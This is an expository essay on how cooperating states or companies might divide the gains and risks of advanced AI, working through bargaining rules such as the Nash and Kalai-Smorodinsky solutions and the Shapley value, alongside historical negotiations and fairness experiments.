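# Dividing the gains and risks of advanced AI under full cooperation

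## What does cooperation solve, and what does it leave undecided?

Dividing the gains and risks of advanced AI is a problem in AI governance, the study of how institutions, laws and norms could steer AI development. It concerns transformative AI, which changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and especially superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Such systems could bring great wealth and better medicine. They also pose existential risks, meaning they could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Somebody has to decide who gets the gains, who bears the risks, how soon to take those risks and how much to leave for later generations.

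Companies and states that all fear a dangerous technology may still race to build it, because each expects the others to go ahead. Much of the research is therefore about treaties, inspections and penalties for cheating. Under full cooperation, all parties share information honestly and keep every agreement they make, though their interests and values may still differ. Real states and companies fall well short of this, but assuming it makes the problem of division easier to see, because it separates disputes that come from mistrust from disputes that would remain without it.

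In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at the University of Oxford, Dafoe (2018) called this kind of inquiry "AI ideal governance". He compared the whole field to building a new city, where some people study the price and strength of steel, others deal with quarrels between developers and residents, and others draw up the master plan. Ideal governance is the master plan, and Dafoe framed its question as "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" He judged it the least developed part of his agenda and of the field at that time.

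### One race and three agreements

Suppose two parties, A and B, can each build superintelligence. If they race, each can expect a payoff of 2, which is low because the race may end in disaster. They could instead sign one of three equally safe agreements. The payoffs are invented numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each party, all things considered.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | A's gain over the race | B's gain over the race |
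|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement favouring A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Even agreement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement favouring B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

An agreement may favour A by giving it more of the income, setting a launch date that suits its population, or exposing its citizens to less of the danger.

Without trust, the parties may race anyway. Suppose a party that secretly breaks any of these agreements gets 7 and leaves the other with 1. Each then does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A and B can rely on each other's word, the dilemma disappears, since both prefer any of the agreements to the race. But trust doesn't give them a reason to choose one agreement over another. A prefers the agreement that gives it 6, B prefers the one that gives A 4, and the payoffs in the table don't determine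 which to choose.

All three agreements lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no change can help one party without hurting another. An agreement giving 4 to A and 5 to B would lie below the frontier, because the even agreement gives A one more unit and B the same amount. Two honest parties would drop the worse agreement as soon as they noticed this.

The race, at (2, 2), is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement and the baseline for measuring its gains. The even agreement looks like the natural choice mainly because the example is symmetrical. Suppose instead that A is well ahead, so that a race would give it 4 and B only 1. With the agreements' payoffs unchanged, the even one now gains A one unit and B four, and the one favouring B gains A nothing. A can complain that it gives up much more than B does. B can answer that a head start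 in building something dangerous does little to justify a larger share of the benefits. Actual negotiations would probably start from unequal positions like these. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of when states might relax such a treaty, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

### How much cooperation to suppose

In its weakest sense, cooperation means that the parties keep their agreements. This is enough to stop the race in the example.

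In a stronger sense of cooperation, each party also honestly tells the other what its systems can do, how dangerous it believes they are, and the worst terms it would accept. Negotiators ordinarily hide the last of these because bluffing can win them a better deal. If A and B were honest, they could fill in the table together and agree on every number in it, but they would still rank the three agreements in opposite orders.

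The strongest sense of full cooperation adds a shared rule for choosing, such as that both parties should gain equally. The choice is then a matter of arithmetic, and in the table it is (5, 5). But this sense assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because if A accepts equal gains, it has already given up its claim to more. Full cooperation therefore includes honesty and keeping promises, but not a shared rule for choosing.

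Experiments with artificial agents suggest how much that last step matters. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines games with several stable outcomes on the Pareto frontier, over which the players have conflicting preferences. In the simplest, two players must pick the same option to get anything. If both pick the first option, they receive 4 and 1; if both pick the second, they receive 2 and 2. The first option gives the larger total, while the second is better for the player who does worse. Tossing a fair coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, 4.5 compared with 4 for either option alone. Each of these three choices follows from a defensible principle that bargaining theorists have named.

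Nobody can gain by cheating in this game, because a mismatch gives the players nothing. Even so, when Stastny and colleagues independently trained agents on games of this type, using learning methods designed to produce cooperation, the agents failed to cooperate. Agents that could switch between principles did considerably better, but an agent that gives way readily is also easier to exploit. These agents could not talk beforehand, as honest human parties would, so the result is a warning that willing cooperators can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would.

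Some points on the frontier are easy to reject. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two Pareto-optimal outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second outcome qualifies because the second player does slightly better in it, but no rule that treats the players impartially would choose it. It is harder to choose among outcomes that a reasonable person could defend.

Parties can reach an agreement that is inefficient or unfair. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), language models bargained over contracts between a buyer and a seller in 160 tasks. The models reached deals easily, but Anthropic's Claude came close to the Pareto frontier in only 21.2 percent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 14.5 percent. For deals that were both efficient and reasonably even, the figures were 8.5 and 8.1 percent, so Claude's lead nearly disappeared.

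### Bargaining between states

Scholars of international relations argued over a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. The leading theory of cooperation held that states could escape the prisoner's dilemma if they dealt with each other repeatedly, since each would fear retaliation for cheating. On this view, the main tasks were to monitor behaviour and design good institutions. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), objected that in global communications states mostly agreed on which outcomes to avoid but fought over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose.

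Krasner's cases were radio and television broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications, and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). In broadcasting and remote sensing, power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, so no common regime emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. In radio frequencies and telecommunications, no state could get its way alone, so states set up common rules. These rules caused little conflict while their only aim was to avoid a result that everyone disliked, such as interference. When new technologies changed the interests at stake and the balance of power, states began to contest the terms, and relative bargaining power largely decided who won. Krasner thought economists overlooked these conflicts and the role of power in them because they habitually looked for inefficiency. A clever proposal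 can help one party at nobody's expense only while the parties are below the frontier. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls a related argument by the political scientist Jack Knight that power does more to shape social rules than most economists suppose.

Krasner's account explains what states did but gives no reason to think that they divided things well. It is still relevant to full cooperation, because parties can be honest and reliable without being equal. A party that could live comfortably without a deal can truthfully say so and ask for better terms. Some drafters of AI treaties accept this openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council, on the grounds that decision-making power should reflect "the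 underlying geopolitical realities".

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, put bargaining and enforcement into one model. Two states first settle which of two deals to adopt and then enforce it. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, and each holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Let x and y be what the first state gets under its better and worse deal (the second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y), let c₁ and c₂ be the yearly costs to the two states of having no deal, and let r be the yearly rate at which they discount the future. If the dispute does not end at once, the expected wait is

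(x − y) / ( r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] ).

If x = 1, y = 0 and each state has costs of 5, the expected wait is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent and ten years at a rate of 1 percent. States that care more about the distant future have more to gain from a favourable deal and lose less by waiting for it. Earlier theorists had welcomed a long "shadow of the future" because it makes cheating unattractive. Fearon argued that it also makes the parties bargain harder over the terms. An agreement that fixed shares in the output of superintelligence for centuries would be an extreme case of this.

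It is less clear how much of this holds under full cooperation. The model allows only two deals, and it has other equilibria with shorter waits. Fearon notes that bargaining models typically predict immediate agreement when parties know each other's valuations and can propose any split. Honest parties who can adjust payments finely might therefore settle quickly. Delay would remain a danger when there are few options, such as whether to launch at all. A quick settlement may also only mean that both sides saw immediately which of them was better able to wait.

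Historical cases suggest that disagreement over terms can delay agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only in 1967, on the eve of the day the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Reconnaissance satellites made it possible to check compliance with missile limits from the early 1960s. After that, the main obstacle between the United States and the Soviet Union in the talks that led to the 1972 arms treaty was disagreement over terms, above all over which missiles to count and at what levels. In 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms, although both sides found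 the arms race costly. He also points to a bias in such evidence. States seldom negotiate seriously unless they expect to be able to enforce the result, so a study of negotiations will find few failures of enforcement.

He also distinguishes bargaining from a worry about relative gains, which is a state's fear that a partner who gains more now will use the extra strength to threaten it later. This is a problem of trust, and a binding promise not to exploit the advantage would remove it. In later work, Tingley similarly traces costly conflict to a rising party's inability to promise restraint. Under full cooperation, states can make that promise, but each would still want a larger share.

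Dafoe warned that it is "foolish to squabble over relative gains" if the squabble makes safe development less likely. This is sound advice for rivals who might still race, but it depends heavily on that condition. Parties who are certain to keep the peace can argue over (6, 4) and (4, 6) without restarting the race, and they need some other basis for choosing between them.

### Is coordination the hard part?

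A sceptic can accept all of this and still think it secondary. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) treats AI development as a trap in which each actor gains by pressing ahead, even though all would be better off under restraint. He considers restraint very difficult to enforce. His index rates transformative AI as a more severe trap than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. He calls the index heuristic and bases the scores on his own assessments, but many people who work on AI governance would share the general picture. If the race in the table had a payoff of minus 100 instead of 2, the difference between 6 and 4 would seem minor.

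On this view, the questions left after the race are ones for ordinary politics. Democracies set taxes, pensions and safety standards every year by voting, compromising and revising, without agreeing on a theory of justice. This argument has considerable merit, and it would be stronger if AI made enough of what people want so abundant that they didn't mind how it was divided. Its weak point is the assumption that existing institutions will still work. Dafoe expected advanced AI to change these old questions so much that earlier answers might no longer fit, and he thought people might have to put their best answer into practice soon.

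Not everyone accepts that coordination is so hard. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk while apparently yielding to the pressure to race. She asks what prevents four such powerful people from agreeing to pause and bringing in the others they need, including the leader of China. Her post is a series of pointed questions and offers no plan for verification, but it shifts the burden onto those who call coordination infeasible to name the obstacle. If she is right, the dispute over terms could arrive sooner than most writers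 on the subject expect.

The terms can also determine whether states cooperate at all. Models of the race usually assign a single value to mutual restraint, which obscures the choice among possible agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models when rival states would enter and keep a treaty on AI, states that its figure represents a very equal agreement. On plausible assumptions about the danger and the prize, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still sign. It would refuse if its odds were better or it feared catastrophe less, and the trailing state could then offer concessions to persuade it to join. A and B would have to agree on the size of those concessions before signing.

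## Which rules could divide a shared gain, and where do they disagree?

Economic theory about how large such concessions should be began in 1950, when the mathematician John Nash reduced a negotiation to the payoffs that the parties can reach together and the disagreement point. An allocation rule is a principle for picking one division from those possible. Theorists judge these rules by their axioms, which are properties that a sensible or fair choice might have. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a rule can either predict what bargainers will do or recommend what they should do. Nash meant his as a prediction. Honest parties looking for a fair division need a recommendation, and an axiom that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

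Suppose A and B can earn 100 units of income from AI together and nothing apart. If A receives x units, its utility is x and B's is 10√(100 − x). These utilities reflect how each party chooses between gambles. A values 50 units for certain the same as a coin toss for all 100, while B values the toss the same as only 25 units for certain, because extra income means less to B the more it already has. Either party would have a utility of 100 if it got everything, and both have zero without a deal.

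### Five rules and one example

The simplest rule is the equal split, which gives each party 50 units whatever their utilities.

For the other rules, let a and b be the utilities of A and B, let a₀ and b₀ be their utilities at the disagreement point, and let aₘ and bₘ be the most that each could get from a deal the other would accept. The utilitarian sum picks the division that maximises

a + b.

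Each unit moved from B to A adds 1 to A's utility, while B's loss per unit grows as B's share shrinks. The gain and loss are equal when B has 25 units left, so A receives 75.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains:

(a − a₀) × (b − b₀).

A receives 66.7 units. At that point, moving one more unit to A would raise A's gain by about 1.5 percent and lower B's by about the same percentage.

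The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain they could have hoped for, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

(a − a₀) / (aₘ − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (bₘ − b₀).

Each party reaches 61.8 percent of its maximum, which means 61.8 units for A.

The egalitarian solution makes the gains themselves equal, again at the highest level possible:

a − a₀ = b − b₀.

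A again receives 61.8 units, but only because both maxima happen to be 100. The table shows how A's share changes if B's utility scale doubles or if A could get 40 units alone.

| Rule | A's units, basic case | B's utility scale doubled | A could secure 40 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Utilitarian sum | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 | 80 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 | 77.1 |
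| Egalitarian | 61.8 | 82.8 | 82.2 |

In the basic case, B's income is 25 units under the utilitarian sum and 50 under the equal split, so the choice of rule can double it.

B's caution reduces its income. If B valued income as A does, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both give each party 50 units. Kıbrıs notes that under both rules, a party does better when the other party dislikes risk more, so B has a reason to understate its own dislike of risk. Under the Nash rule, each party does best by claiming to be as comfortable with risk as it can, and when the parties are dividing a single good, the result is an equal split. B would get 50 units if both parties misrepresented themselves, but it gets 33.3 if both tell the truth. Full cooperation includes honesty, so B would end up with 16.7 fewer units and could reasonably ask for a different rule.

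### What each rule gives up

Nash proposed four axioms. Pareto optimality requires a division where no party can gain without another losing. Symmetry requires equal payoffs whenever the parties' positions are interchangeable. Scale invariance requires the division to stay the same if a party's utility is measured in different units. Contraction independence requires the choice to stay the same if unchosen options are removed.

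Nash proved that his rule is the only one with all four properties, and the example shows why. Scale invariance lets us divide A's utility by 66.7 and B's by 57.7, so that the Nash division has payoffs (1, 1). The frontier has a slope of −1 there, so every feasible pair of payoffs lies on or below the line a + b = 2. If the parties could reach every point up to that line, their positions would be interchangeable, and symmetry and Pareto optimality would force the choice of (1, 1). The actual set of options is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence (1, 1) remains the choice.

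Contraction independence is the most controversial of the four. Suppose a new law prevents A from holding more than 70 units. Only the utilitarian sum gave A that much in the basic case. The Nash solution stays at 66.7, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls from 61.8 to 49.7 because A's maximum is now lower. This looks odd if the law only removes options that nobody would have chosen. Defenders of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can reply that A's claim should shrink because A has lost its best prospects.

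Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a condition on growth. If new options appear and the other party's maximum stays the same, a party must not end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this condition. In a different example, each party's maximum is 100 and the best compromise gives them (75, 75). A discovery then makes (100, 70) possible as well. The product of the gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the Nash solution moves to the new option and B loses 5, even though all the earlier options are still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each party 76.9 through a lottery. If AI keeps adding to what the parties can produce, a party bound by the Nash solution may have reason to resist some discoveries.

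The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger condition, that adding options never makes anyone worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates this condition, because lifting the legal cap adds options but reduces B's share from 50.3 units to 38.2.

| Rule | Always on the Pareto frontier | Independent of utility scale | Independent of unchosen options | Growth never hurts a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
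| Utilitarian sum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the other party's maximum stays the same |
| Egalitarian | Nearly | No | Yes | Yes |

The table's entry for the egalitarian solution is "nearly" because the rule sometimes selects an outcome where one party could still gain without making the other worse off. Among symmetric rules, only the Nash solution has the first three properties in the table, and it lacks the fourth, so no symmetric rule has all four.

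Another weakness of the utilitarian sum is that it doesn't depend on the disagreement point. If A could secure 80 units alone, the rule would still give it 75, and A would do better to refuse. Theorists can fix this by considering only deals that leave both parties at least as well off as no deal. The equal split has the same weakness, and it can also waste resources when there are several goods. If one party has no use for half of what it receives, both could gain from a different division.

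### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Doubling B's utility scale does not change B's behaviour. B still values 25 units for certain the same as a coin toss for 100, and would make the same choice in every other gamble. But A's share under the utilitarian sum drops from 75 units to zero, because every unit now adds at least as much to B's utility as to A's. Under the egalitarian solution, A's share rises from 61.8 units to 82.8, because B needs fewer units to match A's gain.

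Both of these rules compare A's gains with B's, but for different purposes. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967) distinguished comparisons that aim at efficiency, meaning the largest total, from those that aim at sharing the profit equitably. Someone who benefits greatly from each unit should get more if the aim is efficiency, and less if the aim is equal benefit. Comparing people's gains accurately would therefore not settle which rule to use.

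It is unclear whether comparing utility between parties means anything. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a central division in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers that only represent a party's own choices, while the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions treat them as real quantities, such as willingness to pay. Doubling B's utility scale should not move A's whole income if it only changes the units, but it should affect the division if B really benefits twice as much as anyone thought. Choices between gambles can't show which is true. Willingness to pay gives a common measure, but it gives more weight to rich people's wishes, so it is a poor guide to dividing a large new source of wealth.

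### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

Even an agreed scale may not be enough. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, both men wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body could extract 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's could extract 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. In another version, the same numbers described the men's tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's number from 50 to 20 in both versions.

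| Division | Needs, Smith at 50 | Needs, Smith at 20 | Tastes, Smith at 50 | Tastes, Smith at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit to both men | 82% | 82% | 28% | 6% |
| All the grapefruit to Jones and all the avocados to Smith | 2% | 3% | 35% | 47% |
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8% | 4% | 9% | 12% |

When Smith's body became worse at extracting the vitamin, most people compensated him by keeping the benefits equal, which meant giving him all the avocados as before and 8 grapefruit instead of 4. When Smith merely liked the fruit less, few people compensated him, and more of them chose the division with the largest total benefit. Bar-Hillel (1992) later concluded in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* that people give larger shares to those who get less out of a good when it meets a need, and to those who get more out of it when it gives pleasure.

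Support for compensating need fell when Smith could extract only 9.1 milligrams. The share choosing equal benefit dropped to 38 percent. That division would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, although nothing about him had changed. Another 27 percent preferred to give each man 6 grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

In another version, the numbers were what Jones and Smith believed about the vitamin content of the fruit, and nobody knew the truth. 34 percent of people gave each man half of each fruit, which suggests that many thought beliefs shouldn't count. Just over half still equalised the vitamins each man believed he was getting. Honest parties can also disagree about what a share in AI is worth, and this result is little help in deciding whose estimate to use.

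These answers are a problem for every rule that uses only utilities. The numbers for needs and tastes are identical, so such a rule must divide the fruit the same way in both versions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave further evidence with another problem about needs, which involved two vitamins but offered Jones and Smith the same possible pairs of benefits as the original. Only 37 percent chose equal benefit, compared with 82 percent in the original, and 38 percent chose the largest total.

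Most of the respondents were young Israelis applying to the Hebrew University, who had five minutes to choose an answer to one of these problems at the end of their entrance exam. No real money was at stake. But economists and graduate students gave similar answers to some of the same problems, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from haste or lack of training. The answers are evidence of what people find fair, which may differ from what is fair, but anyone who recommends a single formula has to explain why so many people would reject it in one of the two cases.

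One response is to use different rules for different parts of the gain. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, studies a rule that meets everyone's subsistence needs and then divides the rest equally. If A needed 10 of the 100 units to live and B needed 30, they would split the remaining 60 equally, giving A 40 in total and B 60. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, a requirement that could be described as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity.

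### Sharing by contribution

People often think that those who create a gain should have more of it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, turns this idea into a formula. Imagine the parties joining a project one at a time. Each is credited with the amount by which its arrival raises the group's earnings, and its share is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival:

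share of party i = average of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where S is the group already present and v is what a group can earn by itself.

With two parties, each receives what it could earn alone plus half of the remaining gain. A and B therefore get 50 units each in the basic case, and 70 and 30 if A could earn 40 alone. Suppose a third party, C, joins. A owns the computer chips, and B and C each have a research team that could use them. A can earn 100 units with either team, and a second team adds nothing. Neither A alone nor the teams without A can earn anything. A's arrival adds 100 units in four of the six possible orders, so A receives 66.7. B and C each add 100 units in only one order, when A arrives first and that team arrives second, so each receives 16.7.

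The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole gain, treats parties with identical contributions alike, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives the same result whether two projects are divided separately or together. Feldman (2002), describing work by the economist Roger Myerson, notes that it also gives both partners the same gain from working together. Without C, A and B would have 50 units each. When A and C agree to work together, A's and C's shares each rise by 16.7 units.

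These shares are vulnerable to side deals. A could offer B 20 units, keep 80 and leave C with nothing, and both A and B would be better off than under the Shapley value. Full cooperation protects C if all three have already promised to follow the rule, but A and B have little reason to make that promise.

The rule also gives nothing to people who need help but add nothing to the project. A country without chips, researchers or useful data would receive no share, however poor it was. The shares therefore depend heavily on who counts as a party and what counts as a contribution, including whether the millions of people whose writing trained the models have made one.

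The calculation assumes that the parties can transfer the gain among themselves without loss, as they can with money. Safety and political control are harder to transfer this way. *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* compares three approaches to such cases when there are three or more parties. Shapley and the economist John Harsanyi designed their rules to match the Nash solution for two parties, but with more parties the two rules can give different answers from each other. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet proposed egalitarian rules.

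### Does power deserve a larger share?

If A could secure 40 units alone, its share under the Nash rule rises from 66.7 to 80. In general, A receives (200 + d)/3 if it could secure d units alone, so its share rises by one unit for every three-unit increase in d. A can also gain by worsening B's outcome if talks fail. Suppose A would get nothing if talks failed but could harm B enough to leave it with a utility of −20. The Nash rule then gives A 73.5 units, even though the threat adds nothing to the total gain and A never has to carry it out.

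*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) accepts that power will influence the terms of a compromise. It describes two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, a system that would let the winner impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing habitats. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at zero, so its expected payoff from the race equals its percentage chance of winning. Both sides could do better by compromising, because the welfarists could concentrate on the animals that matter least to the ecologists, such as many insects.

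Tomasik assumes a curved frontier on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists get w. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the Nash solution gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. If the chances are equal, the ecologists get about 63 and the welfarists about 61. The result does not depend on the merits of the two causes. Tomasik writes that such bargains are "necessarily weighted by power", since neither side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting.

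This argument sets a minimum for each side, but the Nash solution also uses that minimum as the baseline for dividing everything above it. In the 100-unit example, if A could secure 40 units alone, it would be better off with 50, 61.8 or 75 than with no deal. A's freedom to refuse explains why it must get at least 40, but not why it should get 80 instead of 50.

A could argue that only 60 units should be divided, because it can earn the other 40 without B. That is reasonable if A earned its 40 units through work and investment, and even then the Shapley value would give it 70. The argument is much weaker if A's fallback comes from luck or conquest, and it fails if the fallback comes from an ability to harm B. A fair rule might therefore count what A could produce while leaving B alone and ignore any damage it could inflict. A lead in the race to superintelligence is hard to classify because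 it may reflect both years of costly research and a willingness to risk disaster for everyone else.

The political philosopher John Rawls objected that theories of justice based on bargaining lacked a starting point that was "acceptable from a moral point of view". Yaari and Bar-Hillel show how much the division depends on that starting point. In the fruit problem, the Nash solution gives Jones all 12 grapefruit if both men would get nothing without a deal. It gives him 9 if each would otherwise get half of everything, and 6 if each would otherwise keep only what is useless to the other. When the numbers described needs, only 10 percent of respondents chose any of these three divisions.

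Theorists can also build power into the rule. A weighted Nash solution raises A's gain to the power p and B's to the power 1 − p before multiplying them, and it satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. In the 100-unit example, A then receives 200p/(1 + p) units, which is 50 if p is one third and 88.9 if p is 0.8. Every division of the 100 units is a weighted Nash solution for some value of p, so calling a division one doesn't justify it unless someone has justified the weights.

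### Willing agents with different ideas of fairness

A and B could both want to be fair and still support different rules. Stastny and colleagues studied agents in this position with four simple games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each had one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players collect coloured coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. A new version of the Coin Game and a repeated version of the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) each had several defensible ways to cooperate.

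In the new Coin Game, two coins appear on a grid at once. Both players must step onto the cooperation coin together to collect it, while only one can take the disagreement coin. The players earn the largest total if they always go for the cooperation coin, but this benefits one player more. A rule that also values equality sometimes lets the other player take the disagreement coin.

The researchers trained the agents separately and then matched them with new partners. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, the new pairs generally cooperated. In the other two games, pairs that shared a norm did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different norms usually did much worse. Some of the agents in the new Coin Game used a form of tit for tat, cooperating until they detected cheating and then punishing it. They sometimes mistook play that followed a different fairness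 norm for cheating and punished that too.

The detailed scores for these tit-for-tat agents are more uneven. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome under at least one of the two norms, and zero means cooperation has broken down. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that also valued equality scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 in one arrangement, but 0.92 when the agents swapped norms. A plausible explanation is that agents clash when each holds the norm that favours itself and cooperate when each holds the norm that favours the other. If so, parties might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour.

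Flexible agents could follow either norm. When one noticed that its partner was following a different norm, it picked a norm again at random instead of punishing its partner. Two flexible agents scored 0.91. Breakdowns occurred only when no norm was acceptable to both agents. But a flexible agent that met one insisting on equality always ended up following the equality norm, so insisting was an advantage. Stastny and colleagues also proved that, beyond a certain point, an agent can cooperate better with holders of other norms only by making itself easier to exploit, even if the agents can exchange messages. This is relevant to full cooperation because a party can be stubborn without lying or breaking a promise.

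The experiments are small, with two players, two norms and agents that know each other's payoffs exactly. In one set of runs of the new Coin Game that used a different learning method, nearly all the agents ended up close to the equality norm, and the researchers labelled some of them utilitarian because of slight differences.

Later writers still treat the problem as unsolved. Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists different notions of fairness among the main challenges for cooperation between learning agents. Training agents on human behaviour doesn't obviously help, because people often accept early offers and stop looking for better ones. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) reports that common types of generative model trained on records of people bargaining over camping supplies proposed divisions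 with almost none of the joint gain that the Nash solution would achieve.

Singh and colleagues remedy this by correcting the model's proposals as it generates them, pushing each one towards a larger product of gains and penalising any division that gives a party less than its fallback. The corrected model achieved 54 percent of the Nash standard on the camping data, 89 percent on a second set of human negotiations, and over 99 percent on artificial problems with known solutions. Every proposal gave each party at least its fallback. The method made an agent follow a chosen rule fairly closely, but Singh and colleagues chose that rule themselves, taking the Nash solution as the accepted standard of fairness. Another company could use the same method to train its agents towards equal gains, and the two companies' agents would then disagree about the 100 units just as A and B do.

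## Should shares be agreed before anyone knows who will lead?

Two states racing to build superintelligence may never agree on how to divide the gains fairly. But as long as neither knows who will win, each has a selfish reason to agree to share them, because sharing insures it against losing. Once a state has won, it no longer has that reason, since it doesn't need the insurance.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay by Fin Moorhouse, gives an example. The United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both states are risk-averse. They care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to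 10,000. A logarithm captures this:

u(r) = log₁₀(r).

Winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of zero, so the race has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each state should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the race. An even split would guarantee it 5,000 units, which is practically the same as the average amount it would get from the race, but fifty times the guaranteed amount that has the same utility as the race.

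### How the odds affect the terms

A state with probability p of winning values the race as much as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. The table shows what happens when both sides agree that one of them is ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
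| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is better than the race for both sides unless one is certain to win, but both accept an even split only when each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. An even split has a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, while the race has an expected utility of 4p, where p is a state's chance of winning. A state therefore rejects the even split if its chance is above about 92 percent, leaving its rival's below about 8 percent.

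An even split can be acceptable to a leader, but the leader would get more by bargaining. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, any share for it between 1,585 and 9,994 units leaves both sides better off than racing. The Nash bargaining solution would give the leader about 78 percent of the resources at those odds, and about 88 percent if its chance of winning were 90 percent. Insurance makes it much less likely that either side ends up with almost nothing, but each side's share still depends closely on its power.

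The wide range for an even split also depends on how much the states dislike risk. With a milder aversion, where utility is the square root of resources, the race at even odds would be worth 2,550 guaranteed units to each state, and both would accept an even split only if each had between about a 30 and 70 percent chance of winning. A state with linear values gains as much from the last unit as from the first, so it would have no use for insurance. If both states had such values, sharing would be worth almost no more to them than the race.

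The example also relies heavily on promises. A state that has just won a decisive advantage could keep everything, and no sanction could stop it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step so that neither could win by a single betrayal, program AI systems to carry out the terms even against their owners' wishes, or jointly build an impartial force to police the deal. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture would work. Assuming full cooperation removes this problem, but the deal would probably collapse without that assumption.

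### The cost of waiting

The parties could wait for better information about who is ahead. Suppose they start with equal chances of leading and expect news that will raise one side's chance to 90 percent. Waiting would then reduce the number of units left to bargain over from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side the news favoured.

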